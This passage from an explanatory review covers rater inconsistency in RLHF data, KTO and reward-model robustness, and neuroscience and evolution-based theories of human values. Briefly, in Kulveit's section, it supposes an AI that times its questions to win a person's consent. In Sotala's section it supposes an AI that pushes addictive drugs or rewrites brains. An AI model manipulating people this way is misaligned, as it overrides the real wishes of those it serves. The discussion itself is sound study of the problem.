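Some of these figures overstate the problem. The 56% seems to come from a much wider pool of pairs, since a robustness check lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent. If that pool includes different responses to the same prompt, many of the gaps in scores are reasonable, because one response may be better than the other. The PluriHarms figure also includes some sensible judgements. More than half of its 673 pairs of scores are for prompts that differ in ways that ought to matter, such as a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and a request for a more graphic version.

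Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts give a fairer test because both prompts in each pair contain the same request in different words. For these pairs, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

The strictest test uses 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored the same chatbot's identical response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One rater saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories:

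| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether a celebrity is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's opinion about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

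The neutral answer about the celebrity could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time. But the categories are interpretations, which Ghafouri and colleagues assigned partly by considering whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. That helps explain why all 18 cases of greetings and other small talk were classed as non-attitudes. They also selected the 44 cases for their large gaps, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

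Both datasets also use scores, while RLHF usually uses comparisons. Someone who uses a scale loosely could score a reply 50 one day and 100 the next, but still prefer it to the same alternatives both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

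### Which raters to believe

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens without the less consistent raters. To measure consistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. In simulations with five raters per prompt, filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

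A more detailed count lists 17 prompts that flip when only the more consistent half of raters votes and 11 that flip when only the less consistent half does. If the 18.6% adds these together, filtering changes only about 11% of the verdicts. The filter may also remove careful raters along with careless ones, because someone who distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme will vary more than someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a 100.

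The filter would favour stricter harm judgements, so its designers would need a reason to think the stricter raters are right. The designers would be assuming that consistent answers express values and inconsistent ones are errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

The ratings are also far from pure noise. Most raters' scores varied less within themes than they would have within random groupings. In *PluriHarms*, models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' harm judgements better than models of the consensus did, which would be hard to explain if individuals had no stable views.

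Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies also occur among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the prompt's wording and topic. They also found that traits such as age, education and politics explain almost none of the differences in consistency. This makes it unlikely that a few inattentive raters are responsible. But a person can pass an attention check and still not think hard about a greeting, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves attribute the high scores for repeated prompts to inattention or confusion.

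Another reply is that a richer noise model could handle the problem, for instance by estimating a separate error rate for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but think they would obscure the difference between a rater who has no opinion about two responses and one who is torn between them. Both raters would pick each response half the time, so the model would infer a gap of 0 for both. A designer who knew the difference might ignore the rater with no opinion and ask the torn one a better question. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the less consistent raters lean towards permissive judgements, so their errors won't cancel out in a large sample. A noise model could correct for this lean, but somebody would first have to decide which raters were leaning away from the truth.

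Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret the same word. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, and the reward model will then average ratings of two different qualities.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that one check, repeating 5% of the items, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget for ratings. But they haven't tested whether filtering or reweighting the ratings improves the trained models, and they call this an open question.

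### Building prospect theory into the training

If raters aren't the agents that the Bradley-Terry model describes, designers could start from a better description of people. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took theirs from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain why people don't maximise expected value, as in the Allais choices. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, such as their current wealth. In experiments with money, the typical value function was

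v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and

v(z) = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses.

A gain of $100 then has a value of about 58, and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129. Ignoring how people misjudge probabilities, which the theory treats separately, such a person would refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss unless they could win about $250. This greater sensitivity to losses than to gains is called *loss aversion*. The exponent of 0.88 means that each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.

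Ethayarajh and colleagues compared their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), with a popular alternative to standard RLHF called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of responses, but as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, its formula still comes from the Bradley-Terry model. KTO needs only individual responses, each labeled good or bad.

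For any response, let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier the chatbot is to give it than the original model was. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the chatbot's own responses. The value of a labelled response is

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is good, and

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad responses count, and β here controls how quickly the curve flattens. Training minimises the average of λ − v, with λ standing for whichever weight applies.

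With β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, a good response with r at the reference point has a value of 0.5. The value rises to 0.73 when r is 10 above the reference point, 0.88 at 20 above, and 0.95 at 30 above. Each step adds less than the one before, as with money. Raising r for every response would not help, because the reference point would rise too.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged most of the comparisons. When Ethayarajh and colleagues left out the usual training on good examples, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly on two of them, but the difference was not significant on the Pythia models. On a set of school maths problems, a model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair.

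I doubt that a better account of how people feel about losses made the model better at arithmetic. Ethayarajh and colleagues give good and bad responses a weight of 1 by default, which leaves out loss aversion. When they made bad responses count twice as much as good ones, close to the human ratio of 2.25, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They generally recommend weighting good responses the same as bad ones or slightly more, after adjusting for how many there are of each.

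The shape of the curve matters. The reasoning score fell by 3.6 points without the reference point, and by 9.4 points with a curve that flattens only for gains, as DPO's does. But Ethayarajh and colleagues offer explanations that don't depend on psychology. A curve that is flat at both ends largely ignores responses whose labels the chatbot finds very hard to fit, and some of those labels are probably wrong. They also prove that when raters contradict one another, DPO can make the chatbot favour the response that the minority preferred, while KTO shifts it towards the majority's choice. Both properties would help with noisy labels from any source. They also think a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

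Programmers have since used the same curve with labels that needn't come from people. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code, using feedback from running the code.

Evans and colleagues modelled impatience to correct for it, while KTO trains a chatbot to maximise a loss-averse model of human utility. If loss aversion is a bias, the chatbot would cater to it.

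Later comparisons don't settle how much the psychology contributes. The method proposed in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) beat KTO on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, without KTO's extra settings. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added a model of how people misperceive probabilities to KTO, DPO and a third method. The new versions, trained on responses collected in advance, matched versions that generate fresh responses during training, and they ran up to six times faster. This is better evidence for the psychological approach, because the theory suggested a change that worked. But Liu and colleagues also show that clipping, which engineers introduced to keep training stable, already has much the same effect as one of these misperceptions, so the gain could come from more stable training.

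### Reward models that change their verdicts

Even if every rater had stable preferences, a reward model might not learn them. The experiments in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started with pairs of responses that reward models had ranked correctly. A program found the words that most affected the scores, and GPT-4o rewrote them without changing the meaning. This was repeated until the ranking reversed or the program reached its limit. A substantial share of the rankings reversed, even for leading reward models. Everyday paraphrases would presumably reverse fewer, since the program was searching for ones that would change the ranking.

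In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase prompts and responses without targeting any weakness. A standard reward model's accuracy fell by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of task.

A reward model can score two wordings of the same answer differently and still be formally consistent, because the wordings count as different outcomes. To call the two scores contradictory, designers have to decide that the wording shouldn't matter. Sometimes wording should matter, as when a doctor can give the same bad news kindly or curtly.

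The raters who scored the reactor requests differently were also reacting to wording, and a reward model could learn to do the same. But it could pick up superficial patterns even from consistent raters. For example, if the better responses in its training data are often longer, it may learn to reward length.

Wu and colleagues reduced the problem without a theory of the raters, by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On ordinary chat, their full set of changes to the text lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15.3 points and the new model's by 7.9. The new model was slightly less accurate on the original text, at 90.5% compared with 93.6%.

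## Defining human values by emotion, the brain and evolution

A reward model, like a utility function, records what people chose but not why. Utility functions suit economists, who can model choices without knowing the reasons for them. But Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that an AI needs the reasons, and that utility functions are therefore a poor definition of human values. He thinks the inconsistency of people's preferences is far from the most serious problem with that definition.

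### What a utility function leaves out

One of Sotala's objections is about inner conflict. In a test called Less Is More, a child points to a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

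A utility function also ignores what people feel. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that *wanting* something, in the sense of appetite or craving, and *liking* it depend on different processes in the brain. Some interventions suppress wanting and leave liking intact, and others do the reverse. Sotala thinks things we both want and like should count for more than things we only want. The cigarette on the porch may be something the smoker only wants.

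The two remaining objections are that a utility function can't predict how values will change and can't extend them to new situations. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, since otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. To judge that, you have to know why people wanted to own the air. The rest of the court's decision supports him. It held that the farmer in the case was owed compensation because military planes flying 83 feet above his land had ruined his chicken business.

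This last objection applies to a bare list of preferences, but not to every mind-general theory. Under De Font-Reaulx's formula, for example, an outcome's value depends partly on its effects on other things the person cares about. The formula can therefore distinguish owning the air at 83 feet, which protects the chickens, from owning it at 30,000 feet, which protects nothing. It gives the right answer without assumptions about human psychology, provided that somebody has already told the AI what landowners care about.

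### From rewards to feelings about concepts

Sotala builds his own definition on reinforcement learning, where "reward" and "value" have different meanings. A reward is what the agent receives at a given moment. The value V of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. An agent can learn values by repeatedly adjusting them:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × (r + V(s′) − old V(s)).

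Here s′ is the state that follows s, r is the reward received on the way, and α is the speed of learning. For simplicity, this version doesn't discount later rewards.

Suppose that meeting a snake has a value of −8 for someone, and that α is ½. Zoos have snakes, so after one adjustment the value of being at a zoo falls from 0 to −4. The value of an invitation to the zoo then falls from 0 to −2, even though the invitation itself is harmless. Sotala notes that phobias seem to spread in this way. People who avoid zoos because of the snakes may become anxious about invitations, and then about any situation where somebody might invite them.

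Rewards come from evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, but no organism can observe its lifetime number of descendants and learn from it. Evolution should therefore favour organisms that find things rewarding when those things help them reproduce, such as food. In 2009, Satinder Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing to increase their fitness in the first half of their lives. The reward function that led to the highest fitness still rewarded the agents for practising simple skills during that half, because they needed those skills later. This may explain why children and young animals enjoy play for its own sake.

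A learner also has to recognise when different situations call for the same response. Sotala suggests that concepts serve this purpose by grouping situations according to the rewards they lead to. He cites a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented two screens similarly if they had similar expected rewards, even when they looked different. This is weaker support than it seems, because the program was trained to predict those rewards, while people also form concepts for many other purposes.

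Sotala defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which we have received rewards, and that we have come to value for their own sake. If a concept loses its appeal once the original reward stops, it was only an instrumental value. He also suggests that the brain stores at least part of a concept's value as *affect*, the positive or negative feeling attached to a thought, object or situation.

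The evidence for affect comes from people and from rats. In one study, high-school students' feelings about their mental images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it independently of general worldview. Both results are correlations, so the behaviour or the opinion might have caused the feelings.

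The rat experiment provides better evidence that the brain recalculates value. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes and avoid them. When researchers deprived the rats of salt, the rats began to want it before they had tasted it in that state, and they liked it once they tasted it. A store of past rewards could not have produced this change, because salt had never been rewarding.

However, the change before the first taste was in wanting, while Sotala bases his definition mainly on liking. He chooses liking because wanting without it resembles a compulsion, though he calls the choice a preliminary conjecture. The choice is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it treats the smoker's craving as an error before there is any evidence about the smoker. The assumption seems right for nicotine but less obviously right for a woman who nurses her dying father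 and enjoys none of it. Sotala could answer that the good feeling is attached to the concept of caring for her father rather than to the experience, so the thought feels good even when the work doesn't. But then an AI can't learn what she values by measuring how she feels from hour to hour.

### What an AI would do with the definition

An AI using this definition would first look for a person's sources of reward, such as food, emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps needs for competence and autonomy. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use this map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, the AI would simulate the person living with it, estimate the rewards, and predict how the person would come to feel about it.

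If the AI used only that last step, it would recommend addictive drugs, since they would give a person a great deal of reward. It might also rewrite the person's brain so that everything felt rewarding. To guard against this, Sotala proposes judging the AI's actions by the person's present values, so that it may rewrite a brain only if its owner would approve. This rules out the crude cases, but it also gives present values authority over future ones, a moral choice that doesn't follow from the theory of affect.

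Sotala applies his criteria for a theory of values, four about whether it is correct and four about whether it is useful, to his own proposal and to Sezener's search for the simplest pair of programs:

| Criterion | Sotala's definition | Sezener's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Partly | Allows realistic and unrealistic models |
| Allows for individual differences | Yes | Yes |
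| Testable | Not yet | Not yet |
| Fits existing theories | Moderately | Not yet |
| Can represent any human value | Yes, any concept can be a value | In principle |
| Handles inner conflict and desires about desires | Partly | Seems to exclude inner conflict |
| Handles changing values | Yes | In principle |
| Extends values to new situations | Yes, by simulation | Only by luck |

In Sezener's entries, "in principle" means that the programs he searches over include suitable ones, but a search that favours short programs may not find them. Sotala acknowledges that his framework wouldn't have predicted, for example, that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian moral judgements. It can describe the smoker's wish to quit as bad feelings about being a smoker, but it doesn't explain why the smoker still smokes. Inner conflict was his first objection to utility functions, and he expects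 to need a model of the mind as several competing parts to deal with it.

The theory is less human-centred than it looks, because everything except the role of affect could apply to any evolved creature that learns from rewards. Lewis's Martian might store the value of its concepts in something other than affect, and the rest of the definition would still fit.

### Starting from mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016) have a more practical aim in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They accept that an AI should learn human values by observing people, but point out that it has to start with some assumptions about what to look for. In their example of a bad start, a household robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't recognise that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner.

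They propose to take the starting assumptions from *affective neuroscience*, which studies the brain systems behind emotions. Its founder, Jaak Panksepp, and Lucy Biven distinguish seven systems that all mammals share:

| System | What it does | Main brain areas and chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration and the search for food or safety | Dopamine pathways |
| Rage | Directs attacks at a specific threat | Amygdala, hypothalamus, midbrain |
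| Fear | Makes an animal freeze, then flee | Amygdala, hypothalamus, midbrain |
| Lust | Drives courtship and mating | Hypothalamus |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards offspring and loved ones | Hypothalamus, oxytocin |
| Panic/grief | Causes distress at separation | Midbrain, septal area, anterior cingulate |
| Play | Builds friendships and skills | Thalamus, less precisely located |

Sarma and Hay divide human values into three components: mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. An AI would start with the mammalian values and learn the rest from behaviour, books and films.

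Accurate assumptions about emotion would let a robot learn what people value from fewer observations. Suppose the robot has to determine whether a family is attached to its rabbit or is raising it for meat, and each occasion when someone strokes the rabbit is three times as likely if they are attached to it. A robot that starts with even odds needs five such occasions to put the probability of attachment above 99%. If it takes the care system into account and starts with odds of nine to one in favour, it needs only three, which leaves fewer chances to make a terrible mistake. But a mistaken theory of emotion would be worse than none, because a robot that starts with odds of nine to one against attachment needs seven.

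Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared mammalian core will make human conflicts easier to resolve. Two friends who argue over Indian or Italian food may really want spice and noodles, so Thai food would please both. Many disputes may be like this. But rage, lust and the urge to defend territory are mammalian too, and two people who want the same house or the same husband are still in conflict even if they understand each other.

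The proposal is therefore safer as a description of the people an AI serves than as a plan for the AI's own motives. Sarma and Hay don't distinguish these two uses. They describe desirable behaviour as mammalian values merged with AI cognition, and expect that the AI might find some cultural values unnecessary. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of ways to use neuroscience in AI safety, recommends inferring the goals that human brains pursue without copying them, because the right values for an AI may differ from ours.

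### Why mammals, and which theory of emotion?

It isn't clear why mammals are the right group, since humans are also apes, primates and vertebrates. Apes share more of our social life, so what we have in common with them should be more informative. The group could also be broader than mammals. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) allows that we may share the basis of our emotions with other vertebrates, and points out that even insects have many of the same chemical systems for motivation.

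Claims about a wider group of species are safer but less useful. Even closely related mammals can differ a great deal. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, for example, but meadow voles mostly don't. An AI could learn little about marriage from what the two species have in common. The 2018 paper partly deals with this by adding a category for reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way. Its examples are storytelling, gift giving and loyalty to a group. The new category makes the starting point richer, but most of what it adds is specific to humans rather than shared by mammals.

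Other scientists reject Panksepp's account of emotion. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that there are no inherited circuits specific to fear or anger. In her view, the brain constructs each emotion from bodily sensations, using concepts it has learned from other people. Joseph LeDoux and Daniel Pine proposed in 2016 that one set of brain circuits produces defensive behaviour and another produces the conscious feeling of fear. If they are right, researchers cannot conclude that a rat feels afraid just because it freezes.

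This dispute matters more for Sotala than for the household robot. The robot's design only has to reflect the fact that people protect their children and mourn their pets, which Barrett doesn't deny. Sotala defines affect as a subjective experience, and part of his evidence is that salt-deprived rats "like" salt. Researchers infer this from the rats' face and tongue movements, but on LeDoux's view such movements don't reveal a feeling.

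The findings themselves may also be unreliable. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) raise this problem for their own programme in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*. They cite a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments and found a significant effect in only about 36% of them. They also report Barrett's criticism that much research on emotion relies on questionable interpretations and methods of uncertain reliability. They propose that researchers identify the "linchpin" results that theories of human values depend on, and replicate those first. By 2018 they called this the most immediate next step and had started collecting suggestions for studies to repeat.

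Their worry was justified. In 2016 Sarma and Hay cited a well-known 2008 paper reporting that disgust makes people's moral judgements harsher. A 2015 meta-analysis had found that the effect was small and disappeared after correction for publication bias. Mind-general theories can also be wrong about people, but they don't depend on results like this one.

### Values as evolved adaptations

A definition can also identify human values by their origin and leave their content for later research. Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (online by 18 December 2025) proposes this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should work out what humanity would want with more knowledge and reflection. Dearnaley thinks nobody can tell whether this process would reach a single answer. He would instead tell the AI that human values are the preferences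 about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These range from a liking for flowers and mild temperatures to a sense of fairness, which helps members of a group cooperate.

Dearnaley doesn't expect evolution to have produced a utility function. He thinks our moral intuitions give only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and not others, so his proposal drops the completeness axiom that Thornley criticised. For example, nearly everyone ranks a society that puts individual freedom first and a society that puts cohesion first above human extinction, but people disagree about which society is better. A utility function is compatible with this ordering if it scores extinction lowest, whichever society it scores higher. An AI could therefore be aligned with humanity in many different ways.

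The theory also explains how desires can be mistaken. People evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and the same taste can now lead to diabetes. Evolutionary psychologists call this *mismatch*. An AI that knows about mismatch has a reason to treat some desires as mistakes, and it couldn't get that reason from observing behaviour alone.

But the theory doesn't determine what an AI should do about a mismatch, such as whether to respect our love of sugar, correct it, or invent a better weight-loss drug. Dearnaley concludes that the AI should discuss with us what we would want if we knew more, which brings back a limited form of extrapolation. When a commenter said his idea seemed continuous with extrapolation rather than an alternative to it, he largely agreed. He replied that reflection is an evolved human ability and that his definition gives researchers a firmer starting point.

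Another commenter objected more broadly that human values conflict and some are dangerous. People want power and status, and an AI that copied those desires would be a threat. Dearnaley replied that he means only the values nearly everyone shares, and that an AI should serve human survival without valuing its own. That answer works well for preventing extinction. The commenter responded that politics suggests people are split closer to half and half on questions they can't settle individually, and that the definition gives an AI no guidance on those questions.

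The same commenter argued that evolved morality favours one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answered that in a world of nuclear weapons, it makes sense to count the whole species as the tribe, and that our instinct to draw the line at a small group is now maladaptive. The advice is good, but it relies on survival to decide which of our evolved preferences to keep, so it doesn't come from those preferences themselves. Somebody who cared more about their tribe than about survival would have no reason to accept it.

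His argument against giving moral weight to AI systems has a similar gap. He says doing so is a mistake because our instincts for fairness evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. Where an intuition came from can explain why people have it, but doesn't show when they should ignore it. One reader answered that a sentient being's suffering matters regardless of what the instinct evolved for.

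Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test, and that his project would require AIs to more or less complete the field. His definition gives them a question to research, but it would be less useful for an AI that has to make decisions before the research is done.

### Innate drives in a learning brain

Genes shape what people care about by influencing a brain that learns most of what it knows, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to explain how. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised on this point in January 2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* is more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It learns from scratch, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares to an artificial neural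 network that starts with random connections. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It contains the innate drives and sends the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

This explains how squirrels and humans can have roughly similar learning algorithms but very different interests, since a squirrel's brainstem rewards different things. It also explains why people with similar drives end up with different values, since each person learns from their own experiences.

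Byrnes acknowledges that his picture resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which a rational human brain sits on top of an emotional mammalian one and a reptilian one. He argues that his version escapes that theory's problems because it divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, not by when it evolved. Sarma and Hay's contrast between emotional subcortical regions and a thinking neocortex is closer to the old theory. The two accounts treat the amygdala differently. Panksepp's rage and fear systems run through it, while Byrnes counts it as part of the learner.

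Social drives are the hardest to explain. For genes to make a child feel good when a friend is happy, a hardwired circuit has to respond to the concept of a happy friend. But the child's brain learns that concept from experience and stores it in connections that differ from one brain to the next, so the genes can't specify where it will be. Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem* and sketches a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (latest version May 2026).

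Genes can't easily specify a concept, which limits the drives they can produce. Byrnes doubts that they could produce a drive for social status as such, because the concept is too abstract, and thinks something like a drive to feel liked or admired is more plausible. Aversion to incest may show how genes can work without specifying a concept. According to the Westermarck hypothesis, people lose sexual interest in those they grew up with. Genes could produce this effect without identifying the concept "sibling", by relying on growing up together as a cue that usually goes with it.

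If this is right, Dearnaley's AIs should expect to find crude cues and drives behind human morality, not inherited preferences about fairness or freedom. But the claim that over 90% of the brain learns from scratch is strong, and many evolutionary psychologists have argued that people inherit many specialised mechanisms. Byrnes's division explains less the more of these mechanisms there are in the cortex.

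Byrnes intends some of this to apply to any learner of the same kind. He thinks the brain uses a version of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, and that future AI systems may use it too. Such a system would need a reward function, and he thinks a drive like curiosity is plausibly essential for general intelligence. A programmer who wanted to reward an AI for kindness would also face the symbol grounding problem. But most of the drives, such as the drive to be kind to friends, are specific to humans or other animals, and a designer could leave them out or add others. Byrnes thinks developers could build an AI with an innate drive to make paperclips, and will probably build some with drives unlike any of ours unless they try hard not to.

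The theory therefore has a general form with human content, and it gives no reason to expect that an intelligent learner will share our values. As one route to safety, Byrnes proposes in a later chapter of the series working out how human social instincts operate, so that developers could build something similar into an AI. But he thinks nobody can say in advance whether such an AI would treat humans as members of its own group, as outsiders, or as things to which the instincts don't apply.

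Even a complete account of these drives would not settle what a smoker who wants to quit values. In an online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, Byrnes distinguishes everything a person wants from what they would describe as their deepest values, perhaps after reflection. Explaining the first is a matter of how the brain works, but the second requires someone to decide first what kind of reflection counts. He asks whether two brothers who are addicted to cigarettes and want to quit have similar or opposite values if one succeeds and the other smokes for the rest of his life. The person he was talking to had suggested defining values by what people's actions tend to bring about, which would make the brothers' values opposite, but conceded that the word fits better with what people say they want.

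### The body's values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks alignment researchers are wrong to look first for a method that would work for any possible values and leave the actual values for later. In a 2022 essay, he argued that even if such a method seems to work, we can't be sure until somebody tries it on the full range of real human values, including religious, sexual and political ones, and the results satisfy people outside the field as well as AI safety experts.

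As a point about testing, this is hard to dispute. Shah and colleagues' exact algorithm succeeded with an optimal demonstrator but failed with a noisily rational one, and tests with optimal demonstrators alone would not have revealed the failure. The full range is too large to test, but a method that has only inferred where people want to land a toy spacecraft has been tested on very little of it.

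More unusually, Miller claims that the range includes values of the body. Our bodies regulate temperature and blood sugar, fight cancer and repair wounds, mostly without our knowledge. He compares this to a thermostat, which has a goal without being conscious of it, and argues that an AI should serve such goals too. Because organs can't report their goals, the AI would need detailed knowledge of biology. For instance, a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash should have information about which injuries would harm its passengers most.

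The car example is a good argument for teaching AIs medicine, but it doesn't show that the passengers' organs have values, because the passengers themselves already want to avoid injury. The thermostat comparison is also open to Block's charge of liberalism, because if regulating a temperature is enough for having values, then thermostats have them, and a tumour that spreads through a body could too.

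Miller's view differs from ordinary concern for health in cases where brain and body conflict. A girl with anorexia says she is too fat to eat, while her body shows signs of starvation. Miller suggests that her AI assistant might give more weight to her body. But he also describes a patient in constant pain from a terminal disease who wants to die while their body keeps working to stay alive, and he thinks we might want the AI to follow that patient's written instructions. The assistant can learn from biology what each body is doing, but not why it should overrule the girl and obey the patient.

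## Treating one person as several agents

Miller's assistant has to judge between a brain and a body. The smoker who wants to quit may present the same problem within the mind alone, if one person is made up of several parts that want different things. A theory of values then can't assume that a person is a single agent, and has to pick out one part or explain how to combine them.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, sketches such a mind in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and tries to reduce the errors, either by improving the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Kulveit's best guess is that motives arise when parts of the mind each track a variable, "predict" its desirable level, and signal an error when the variable is not at that level. One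 part might track hunger and another social status, which takes far more computation. In the smoker, a part that tracks nicotine might signal a growing error all morning until the person goes out to the porch. The cigarette removes that error but increases the error from a part that tracks health.

On this view, the parts may have something like utility functions while the person has none. Kulveit compares the person to two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player may have clear goals, but their joint results over many rounds don't look like the choices of someone with sensible preferences. He also thinks beliefs and motives become hard to separate. Someone who strongly expects to fail may act in ways that cause the failure, because failing also makes a prediction come true, and an observer could mistake the expectation for a wish.

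The neuroscience is the weakest part of the proposal. Kulveit was 95% confident in predictive processing as an account of perception, but only 60% confident in its extension to action. A commenter objected that some versions of the extension reproduce an expected utility maximiser exactly, so the framework doesn't imply a divided mind. The commenter added that people seek out novelty more than a mind built to avoid surprise would. But the consequences for alignment depend only on the claim that several parts with different goals share control of what a person does.

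### Four things an AI could align with

If that claim is right, an AI "aligned with the smoker" could mean any of four things. It could mean one that goes by what the smoker ends up approving, without asking questions. That AI would learn only which part of the smoker won each contest. When the parts are deadlocked, the smoker may do nothing and express no opinion, which the AI could mistake for indifference.

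An AI might ask questions instead, but the choice of question can give one part of the person more influence than another. A smoker who is asked at breakfast whether they hope to see their grandchildren grow up will honestly say yes, and will just as honestly say yes when offered a light at a party. An AI that benefits from agreement could learn which question to ask and when, and so get consent to almost anything the parts disagree about.

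Another approach is to copy the whole system, including how it settles its conflicts, for example by training a neural network on a lot of human data. Kulveit worries that the parts may not gain equally when the copy gets more computing power. A part that follows social status might grow much stronger than one that follows hunger, and the outcomes of some conflicts could reverse.

Finally, designers could tell the AI to try to do what the person wants and leave it to work out what that means. The AI might settle on a part of the person that wants to be the one it serves. But another part could want that too, and the instruction wouldn't determine which of them the AI should serve.

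The commenter who disliked the neuroscience was more optimistic about the alignment problem. On this view, if a mind is a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, an AI needs only a fair way to divide things among them. Someone would still have to identify the agents and decide what is fair.

### A committee of two

Suppose two parts of a person order a pizza together. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

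| Pizza | Pepperoni part | Mushroom part |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

Each part has a utility function, and either can veto a change that lowers its utility. Together they will swap a plain pizza for any other, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, but they will never swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Adding a free drink worth 0.1 to each part wouldn't persuade them to swap in either direction, so they aren't indifferent between the two. Together, the parts have a gap in their preferences, as in Thornley's example of the lawyer and the musician, although neither part has one on its own.

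Such a committee never accepts a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with, because no trade may lower any member's score. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth says he came to this idea by asking what the utility function of the world's financial markets is. He concluded that a market of utility-maximising traders is inexploitable but has no utility function. The trades it accepts depend on its history, because different histories make different traders rich. He argued that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of this kind.

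Viewing a person with preference gaps as several agents doesn't show that there are separate agents in the brain, because the gaps could also come from a lack of information or time to think. The veto also matters, because without it the whole can have cyclic preferences even when every part is consistent. Suppose three parts decide by majority, and their rankings are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the whole could fall victim to a money pump.

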